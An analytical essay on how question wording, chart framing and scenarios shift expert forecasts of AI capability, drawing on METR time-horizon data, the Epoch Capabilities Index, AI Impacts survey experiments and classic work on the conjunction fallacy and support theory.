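# How framing and outlying results affect expert forecasts of AI capability

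## What it means for an AI forecast to depend on its framing

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how high they will score on a test by a given date. Most are judgmental forecasts, meaning they rest at least partly on a person's judgment. Psychologists have known for decades that people's judgments can shift with the wording of a question or the layout of the data, even when the substance is the same. It is less clear how far this holds for AI forecasters, many of whom know the data well.

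In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released new estimates of the length of task that leading models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. An exponential trend fitted to models released since 2019 doubles every 196.5 days. The doubling time falls to 130.8 days if the series starts in 2023, and to 88.6 days if it starts in 2024. A newsletter could therefore truthfully report that task length has doubled every six or seven months since 2019, or that it has doubled every three months since 2024. The highest estimate was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Another year of growth would raise that to about 19 hours on the trend since 2019 and about 93 hours on the trend since 2024.

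Readers of such a series usually have a view already. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart for signs that progress is slowing, speeding up, or following the course they already believed it was on.

### Who makes the forecasts, and how

Researchers forecast AI in large surveys, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, do so on paid panels. Members of the public enter probabilities on forecasting websites, and small groups publish their own models and scenarios. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some recent informal forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees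 "a reasonable chance" of a very deadly disaster within six months. Survey organisers ask for numbers partly because nobody can score a phrase like "a reasonable chance".

They ask in two main ways. A fixed-year question names a year and asks for the probability that the event happens by then. A fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for the year by which the event is that likely. Someone who gives 50% for 2032 on the first kind should answer 2032 when the second kind names 50%, since both questions pick out a point on one curve of belief. (AI researchers' answers often do not line up like this, as the next section shows.)

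Organisers then usually report a median or an average. In *Forecasting*, a review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note that combining forecasts works well, and helps most when the forecasters' errors are not highly correlated. But if everyone on a panel saw the same caption over the same chart, any bias it caused would shift their forecasts in the same direction, and taking the median would not remove it.

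### Two measures of capability

A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and do not allow comparisons between models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1.

To build it, METR first needs a human time for every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and take the geometric mean of their successful completion times. Where they have no reliable timings they use estimates. The model then attempts each task, six times in the current procedure. Last comes a logistic regression, which, in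 the account given by Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the fitted curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the formula gives one half. For the 80% horizon one solves p(t) = 0.8 and gets t = h · 4^(−1/β), so that with β = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

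A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. METR finds that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks cover only part of intellectual work. They are self-contained, mostly from software, and have results that a program can check. The human times are based on someone new to the project, more like a freelance contractor than an experienced employee.

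METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. In the January table, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, about a ninetieth of Opus 4.5's, which would look like zero on a linear axis. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and its slope depends only on the doubling time, so a reader can spot a change of pace by looking for a bend. But the logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small. METR gave Opus 4.5 an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, and it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

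The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. No one benchmark works for long. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 got 87% on the mock competition and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Because the tests overlap in this way, a statistical model can link them into one scale:

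performance(m, b) = σ(α_b · [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that reflects how much that benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,123 evaluations of 147 models on 39 benchmarks in a late 2025 edition.

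ECI points have no natural meaning. In that edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores exactly 130.00 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.00, which suggests that Epoch pinned the scale to those two models. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so asking when the ECI will double makes no sense, and its growth is described in points per year instead. The ECI also doesn't need a logarithmic axis, because each added point already multiplies the odds implied by a benchmark score by a constant factor.

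Both measures have become hard to interpret for the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that call for judgment.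 Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful.

GPT-5's score of 150 on the ECI is now a starting point rather than the frontier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors), the blogger thezvi relays a separate estimate that METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate compares rates of gain on the index, but a hurried reader could take "twice the rate" to mean twice as capable.

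### What counts as a framing effect

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question or dataset is presented while its content stays the same. To check that the content is the same, we can ask whether someone who has all the data and understands every term would answer both versions alike. If that person would but real respondents do not, the presentation has changed their answers.

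The two sentences about METR's series are two frames for the same evidence when they are captions on the complete chart, because readers can work out either doubling time from it. Printed alone, they give readers different evidence. A reader who knows only that task length has doubled every three months since 2024 lacks the earlier years, and one who knows only the average since 2019 cannot tell that the recent pace was faster. These two readers should give different forecasts. Much of what is loosely called "framing" in AI forecasting is this kind of difference in evidence.

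When new information changes a forecast, the change can look like an effect of framing. thezvi concedes that from public models alone one could argue for a single step up at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks that once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, the data fitted acceleration instead. Forecasters who moved from the first account to the second had seen new data points, so their change of mind is not evidence of framing. Being misled by a factual error is not a framing effect either. For example, Newsroom America gave the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, when METR had found about seven.

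Ambiguous wording can lead respondents to answer different questions. Suppose a survey asks when an AI system will have a time horizon of one week, and only half the respondents take this to mean a system that runs unattended for a week. A fully informed reasoner would give a different date for each meaning, so the remedy is a better definition.

Anchoring occurs when a number that respondents have just seen shifts their estimates towards it. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimates were 25 and 45, respectively. A fully informed reasoner would ignore the wheel, so anchoring is an error, as a framing effect can be. Unlike framing, however, anchoring involves adding something to the question rather than just rephrasing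 it. The two effects easily mix in AI surveys because a fixed-year question has to state a year, which may act as an anchor.

### When the wording is itself evidence

The definition assumes that the wording can change without changing the content. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie disputed this in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, so that each is true whenever the other is, a listener can learn different things from them, because speakers do not choose between them at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the glass was probably full earlier. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for the way a speaker's choice of frame reveals something the speaker knows or believes.

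The objection applies fairly directly to AI. An organiser who writes that horizons have doubled every three months since 2024 chose that starting year, presumably because they think something changed around then. A respondent who follows the field less closely may sensibly give weight to that choice. The objection is strongest where readers cannot see the data. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November report, so most readers had to rely largely on how people who had seen it described it.

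Respondents may sensibly infer something about the asker from a question's wording, so a shift between two versions of a question does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. An experimenter can test for this by telling respondents that a coin toss decided which version they got. If they believe it, they can no longer learn anything about the asker from the wording, and a shift that came from sensible inference should disappear. The experimenter can also ask respondents what they think the asker expects, and check whether those who shifted are the ones who drew a conclusion about it. A more direct method is to show each person both versions and ask whether they stand by the difference in their answers. Someone who says that the questions are the same and that they should have given the same answer is identifying their own shift as a mistake.

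Respondents can reasonably treat the start year as expert opinion, but doing so will mislead them if organisers picked that year because it makes a striking headline.

### Whether a frame helps or hurts

Suppose the shift is real. It remains to ask which version brought people closer to the truth, and for that one needs outcomes and a way to score them. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. Take ten events of which seven happen, and two groups who saw different frames:

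70% on every event: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21  
90% on every event: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

The first group is perfectly calibrated. The second is overconfident and scores no better than someone who says 50% every time. If nine of the ten events had happened, the first group would have scored 0.13 and the second 0.09, so the frame that raised confidence would have improved accuracy. We therefore can't tell from the size or direction of a shift alone whether it makes forecasts more accurate. Accuracy also depends on distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The first group didn't do this, and a forecaster who could separate the seven events that happened from the three that did not would score closer to zero.

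AI forecasts are hard to score in this way. A question about the arrival of human-level AI resolves once, if at all, and benchmark questions tend to resolve together, because one surprising model can settle a dozen of them in a week. AI capability may also exceed the range that a test can measure reliably. Both of the one-year forecasts from METR's January series, 19 hours and 93 hours, are above the 16 hours at which METR stopped considering its task suite reliable, so those tasks could not have shown which forecast was closer. New tasks extend the range but also change the quantity being measured, so a forecasting question has to specify which version of the test will resolve it. When METR revised its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131.

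A forecast also has to be about the right target. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a framing could improve people's forecasts of METR's benchmark while making their forecasts of AI's performance on real research less accurate.

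Whether the effect of framing matters in practice depends on how the forecast will be used. A company that will tighten its security once models reach a 40-hour horizon has to start preparing now if it believes the 93-hour forecast, and can wait if it believes the 19-hour one. If its threshold is 16 hours, it has to make the same preparations under either forecast, even though one is nearly five times the other.

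## How question wording changes experts' dates for advanced AI

The most direct evidence of framing effects in AI forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 researchers in the title, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, answered a fourth round in December 2024.

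*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of a survey of researchers who had published at six venues the year before. Of those contacted, 15% took part. The survey team gave random groups of participants different versions of the same question, a design known as a split-ballot experiment. The response rate makes it hard to say what AI researchers in general believe, but it matters much less for comparing the versions, because participants were assigned to them at random.

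### Naming the year or naming the probability

Half the respondents got fixed-year questions throughout the survey and the other half got fixed-probability questions. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fixed-year group estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probability group estimated how many years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

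Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-year answers put a 50% chance of advanced AI 34 years from 2023, in 2057, and the fixed-probability answers put it 17 years away, in 2040. This 17-year difference within a single round is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the survey's combined date moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. The paper's abstract presents that 13-year move as a major change of opinion.

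The effect is visible before any statistical processing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the medians of the raw 2023 answers. The second row of the table is for a different milestone, the automation of all occupations, which is discussed below.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
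|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% | not asked |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | not asked | 10% |

For all tasks, the fixed-year format roughly doubled the median forecast compared with the other format, from 5 to 10 years for a 10% chance and from 20 to 40 years for a 50% chance.

Question wording also affects forecasts for individual jobs. When asked about 2043, the median fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work of a retail salesperson. Adamczewski found that someone in the fixed-probability group who named 2043 as the 50% year would have given a later date than about 85% of the others in that group.

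AI Impacts found the same effect in 2016. Its *Chance date bias* reports that fixed-year questions produced later dates both from AI experts and from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who answered while the survey was being prepared. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect again in a separate team's 2019 survey of researchers with papers at two machine learning conferences. That survey used a looser definition, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In a regression that included respondents' demographics, the fixed-probability format shortened the time to a 50% chance by 57%, which would turn a fixed-year answer of 40 years into about 17. The effect therefore does not depend on one definition or one set of respondents, though all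 these surveys used much the same pair of formats.

The reason the formats produce different answers is less clear. The named years may act as anchors, as the previous section suggested. A person who sees "40 years" as the last of three options may take it as a sensible outer limit and spread their answers within it. The fixed-probability format also influences answers, because asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that there is such a year. Someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive can express this only by entering a huge number. Some respondents did, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of machine intelligence was 457,000 years. Most people presumably accept the premise and name a year within a century or so. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because they hardly varied the years and probabilities they offered.

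The surveys cannot show which question format produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues both say that they do not know, and the main milestones are too far in the future for the forecasts to be scored.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the published result is one curve for the whole group. To get there, Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a flexible curve that starts at zero now and climbs towards 100%:

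F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θ^k) · ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives within t years. The scale θ, in years, stretches the curve along the time axis, the shape k determines how slowly it gets going, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. A computer picks the k and θ that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the stated probabilities:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

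The median fixed-probability answers for all tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years fits an imaginary respondent who gave those answers well, reaching 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. The same curve gives a 24% chance within 10 years and 81% within 40. When the fixed-year group was asked for the chances within 10 and 40 years, its median answers were 10% and 50%.

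A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and some fits are poor. Adamczewski shows one case in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma with curves that pass through every point and found that the group result barely changed.

A bigger problem is that the gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues point out, even for a respondent who thinks the milestone may never come. For all occupations, the median fixed-year answers were 0%, 2% and 10%, and the survey asked about nothing beyond 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years matches those answers almost exactly, and it reaches 50% after about 158 years. No respondent to the fixed-year questions named such a date. It comes from assuming that the probability keeps rising along a gamma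 curve after it reaches 10%. The late dates for the automation of all occupations therefore depend partly on the choice of curve as well as on the experts' answers.

Finally, Grace and colleagues combine the forecasts by averaging all respondents' fitted probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average crosses 50%. Averaging the respondents' years instead would not give a useful date, because the mean answer to the question about a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 784,000 years.

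Averaging probabilities also gives weight to a minority with strong views. The mean chance of automating all occupations within 50 years was 25% and the median was 10%, because most people gave low numbers and some gave very high ones. Adamczewski takes the median of the fitted curves, and Zhang and colleagues take the median of the gamma parameters. These choices change the early and late parts of the curve but hardly move its midpoint. For instance, the 2016 survey's 50% date for machine intelligence is 2058 under Zhang and colleagues' method and 2061 under AI Impacts', a small difference compared with the effect of the question format.

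### All tasks or all occupations

A second experiment in the survey showed a much larger effect. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor" instead of machine intelligence. The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor as the point when this is true of every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents were to ignore any advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

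In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered about tasks put the 50% date at 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations put it at 2116. Grace and colleagues report a gap of more than sixty years in each of the first three rounds. AI Impacts fielded another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about that round on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, a slightly smaller gap of 56 years. The article doesn't break the results down by question format, so it is unclear whether the fixed-year answers again came out later.

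The gap between tasks and occupations appears within each question format, so a difference between formats cannot explain it. In the table above, the forecast time until a 50% chance is 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. The forecast chance within 20 years is 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every task in a surgeon's job, or in any other job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than machine intelligence. Yet the experts expected it two generations later, even though it looks like the easier milestone. If the two descriptions refer to the same event, this is a framing effect by the definition used here, as Grace and colleagues also say. But they do not claim to know the cause, and the two sets of questions differed in more than one way.

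Only the respondents who dated machine intelligence were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The others would have had good reason to give later dates if they expected a war or collapse to hold up research. The mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for machine intelligence and 12.3% for full automation. If the two milestones are the same and disruption accounts for the whole difference, the chance of avoiding disruption can be at most 12.3/34.7, or about 35%. Respondents would then have to think a major disruption of science within 20 years about 65% likely. Using the medians, 30% and 2%, that figure rises to 93%. This calculation is rough, since averages over different people do not divide so neatly, but the instruction seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

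Perhaps "occupation" and "task" simply mean different things to people. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may picture physical work when they read about occupations and screen work when they read about tasks. The survey offers some evidence on this, because it asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care practitioners came third, and no manual trade made the top five. People who were delaying full automation because of plumbers and roofers would probably have named plumbers and roofers. (AI researchers may of course just find their own line of work the hardest to imagine losing.)

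Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and instead estimated when employers would actually have replaced all workers. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, unlike "machine intelligence". This would be a misreading of the question rather than a framing effect in the strict sense, and the published answers don't rule it out.

The remaining possible explanation is that earlier questions influenced the answers. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. With that hard case in mind, they couldn't sensibly give an earlier date for full automation. Respondents dated machine intelligence without first looking for the hardest task. If so, the later date, for full automation,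 may be the more carefully considered one.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that the experts' date for machines outdoing people at every task may be too early by their own standards. Respondents gave that an even chance of happening within 24 years. But when they dated 39 specific tasks, they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. These answers can be consistent, because human mathematicians hardly ever solve a Millennium problem and a machine might surpass them without solving one. Still, it seems unlikely that many respondents considered the hard cases before they dated "every task".

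The instruction about scientific activity seems the weakest of these explanations and the preceding questions a strong one, but the survey cannot settle this because everyone who gave a date for full automation answered the same questions first. To separate the effect of those questions from that of the word "occupations", an organiser would have to omit them for a random half of respondents.

### Have the experts changed their minds?

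Organisers repeat these surveys to learn whether experts are changing their forecasts. Question wording also makes this harder to judge, because the apparent change can depend on which version of the question you look at.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey. They got 84 responses and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers, given in the same format both times. This group's 50% date for machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076 in little more than three years, but with 49 people the difference was not statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060, against 2058 in 2016, but they were dating a looser milestone, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task. An easier milestone should have an earlier date, so forecasts may have moved later even though the two dates are similar.

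The two formats, which both count years from the day of the survey, can also record the same change of mind differently. A fixed-probability respondent who answered "20 years" in both 2016 and 2019 moved the date from 2036 to 2039. To keep the old date, that person would have had to answer "17 years" in 2019, and few people give such unrounded numbers. A fixed-year respondent can show a small change by raising a probability from 10% to 15%. People who like round numbers may therefore seem steadier in one format than in the other.

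The samples are also tiny, since an even split of the 49 would leave about 25 people per format. Individual dates vary enormously. In the much larger 2023 survey, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of machine intelligence ran from 7 years to 50. With so few people and such varied answers, a few people changing their minds can determine whether a shift is significant. One format could easily show a significant delay while the other showed none, and a writer who had only one of the results would report either that experts had become more cautious or that their views had not changed. Even both results together would not establish that the formats respond differently. That requires testing the difference between the two shifts directly, and about 25 people per format will rarely be enough.

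The case for a real update is stronger for the later surveys. Grace and colleagues note that even the fixed-year answers of 2023, at 34 years, were shorter than the 2022 forecast for both formats combined, at 37. A change in the mix of formats cannot explain that. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the shift was significant when they tested it among fixed-probability respondents alone (p = 0.0052). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reported raw median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. By 2023 these had fallen to 40, 70 and 100. In the fitted curves, however, the 50% date for full automation moved earlier between 2016 and 2023, while the 10% date moved later.

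### Percentages, odds and very small risks

Some wording changes make little difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research for a random subset of respondents, which did not measurably change support for such research. They also asked in several ways how likely human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was. The median estimate was 5% when the stated cause was "future AI advances", with or without the phrase "within the next 100 years", and 10% when it was human inability to control future AI systems. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods presents the similarity of these answers as a sign that the result is robust.

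The agreement is real, but the higher figure, 10%, is for the narrower question. Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The means are in the same order, 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general, and given the size of the groups, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. As with tasks and occupations, the more specific description seems to have made respondents think of something that the general one did not.

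Medians of this kind also move in jumps, because so many respondents answer 5% or 10%. Portfolio reports that the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10% by the end of 2024, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The scale on which people answer can have a much larger effect. In 2023, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates about existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues report that estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how people were asked to answer, with far lower estimates from those who saw example odds for rare events. People answering in percentages will often write 1% when they mean "hardly any chance", rather than a number as small as 0.0001%. When they answer in odds, "1 in a million" is as easy to write as "1 in 100". The examples probably matter too, because they show people what a tiny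 probability looks like and may also anchor them on tiny numbers.

This is the largest wording effect in the literature on AI risk, but it was found among members of the public estimating a very small probability, so it doesn't discredit expert forecasts in general, as people sometimes imply when they cite it. Answers can differ by a factor of a million only if some of them are close to zero. A researcher who thinks a milestone has an even chance by 2047 can write 50% or "one in two", and has no reason to give a wildly different number on either scale. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, but training in quantitative work might reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes it unlikely that a few more examples of rare events would bring their estimates close to zero.

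### What pooling does to the answers

Grace and colleagues give the two question formats equal weight and combine them into one curve. This is a reasonable compromise as long as nobody knows which format is more accurate. If every round splits the formats evenly, and each format shifts answers by about as much as before, the shifts cancel when one round is compared with the next. The trend from 2060 to 2047 to 2042 is therefore more trustworthy than any of the three dates.

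But pooling the answers from both formats would remove the bias from the combined date only if one format's dates were too early by as much as the other's were too late. There is no particular reason to expect that, and both could be too late. Someone who reads "2047" also cannot tell that respondents' dates clustered around 2040 or 2057 depending on which format they were randomly assigned.

Adamczewski was the first to pool the forecasts for tasks and occupations. He gives them equal weight, and his combined curve reaches a 20% probability in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He pooled them because he expects readers who are given two results to pick one. He checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*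 (2026) warns of "significant framing effects" in expert surveys, yet it quotes 2047, the date for tasks, for machine intelligence.

A pooled date would have made that kind of selection harder, but it doesn't correspond to any question the respondents were asked. If the two descriptions mean the same thing, 2073 averages out a framing effect. If respondents took "full automation of labor" to mean that employers had replaced everyone, 2073 averages the dates of two different events, as if one averaged the dates of an invention and of its universal use. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement.

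Pooling also makes experts look more divided than they may be. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Part of that range reflects disagreement between people, and part comes from the four combinations of format and milestone that the survey assigned at random. Adamczewski grants that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable, but he thinks a usable summary has to combine the versions, with the separate results available alongside. He points out that the earlier papers already merged the two formats in their headline figure, without comment, while keeping tasks and occupations separate.

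## How scenarios and stories change probability estimates

The AI Impacts surveys describe each milestone in a sentence or two. Other exercises describe a whole future, with named achievements, causes and dates. This creates a difficulty, because every detail added to a description makes it less likely, or at best no more likely, to come true in full. Let A be "AI systems automate AI research by 2030" and B be "a cheap new memory chip makes this possible". Then

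P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Automation through the chip is one way automation can happen, so it cannot be more likely than automation overall. It may still seem more likely because the chip gives a reason for automation to happen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

### A break in relations, with and without Poland

In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described a test of 115 professional forecasters at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47%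 in the second, more than three times as high.

A pair of questions about oil gave a smaller gap. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that mentioning the price rise made less difference here because anyone who imagines such a drop thinks of prices anyway.

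No individual forecaster was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. The two groups' averages cannot both be right, but it is unclear which was further off. Poland was under martial law at the time, and the longer question may have reminded people of a plausible route to a break that the other group overlooked. In that case, at least part of the mistake was that the group given the short question estimated too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about probabilities this small.

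Critics have mostly attacked a different experiment from the same paper, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Critics argue that some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. This objection is weaker against the Istanbul result, because nobody in that experiment saw the two descriptions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fit each description. That remedy is hard to apply to AI forecasts, because a forecast for 2030 is about a single future and there is no group of cases to count.

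### Why listing the ways raises the total

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which represents how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability someone gives to A as against an alternative B is

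P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the ways an event could happen, or "unpacking" it, reminds people of possibilities they had missed and makes the others more vivid. Suppose that "AI progress stalls" has a support of 2 for a forecaster and "progress continues" has 6. The forecaster then gives a stall a probability of 2/8, or 25%. If an organiser splits the stall into a shortage of chips, a loss of investment and a restrictive law, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the probability of a stall rises to 3.5/9.5, or 37%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

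Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of American deaths. On average, the students put natural causes at 58% when they judged them as one category, and at a total of 73% when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. More than nine in ten deaths were natural, so judging causes separately made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones.

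Experts also show this effect. In a 1995 study by Redelmeier and colleagues, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about the same hospital patient, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death during the stay to survival beyond ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

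Adding detail can also lower an estimate. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a category a lower probability when its description listed untypical examples, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis for "disease". Splitting an event into steps that must all happen will usually lower the estimate too. Seven steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 21%. That calculation is valid only if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and a forecaster who forgets this will often end up too low. A scenario writer can therefore raise an estimate by listing alternative routes to an outcome, or lower it by listing every step the outcome requires.

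### Tetlock's experts imagine the future

Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts in his long study *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covered 284 experts and about 82,000 probability estimates. In one exercise, specialists on Canada and experts in other fields judged the chances of several futures for the country, including Quebec's secession, and then worked through scenarios of how each might come about. A similar exercise dealt with Japan. Scenario consultants recommend this kind of exercise as a cure for overconfidence because it forces people to take seriously futures they would otherwise dismiss.

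Tetlock found that after imagining scenarios, experts raised their probabilities for many of them at once, so that the chances of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was larger among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, than among the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. The foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of the study, but their willingness to entertain other possibilities seems to have made them easier to sway with scenarios.

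The exercises did not improve accuracy, and the foxes' forecasts got worse. This was partly because the scenarios were mostly about change, while the status quo mostly persisted in Canada and Japan. Still, Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995, so experts had good reason to take secession seriously. Forecasts that take large changes seriously might also be more accurate in a field where such changes are common. AI forecasters have often expected too little change, and imagining more of it could have helped them.

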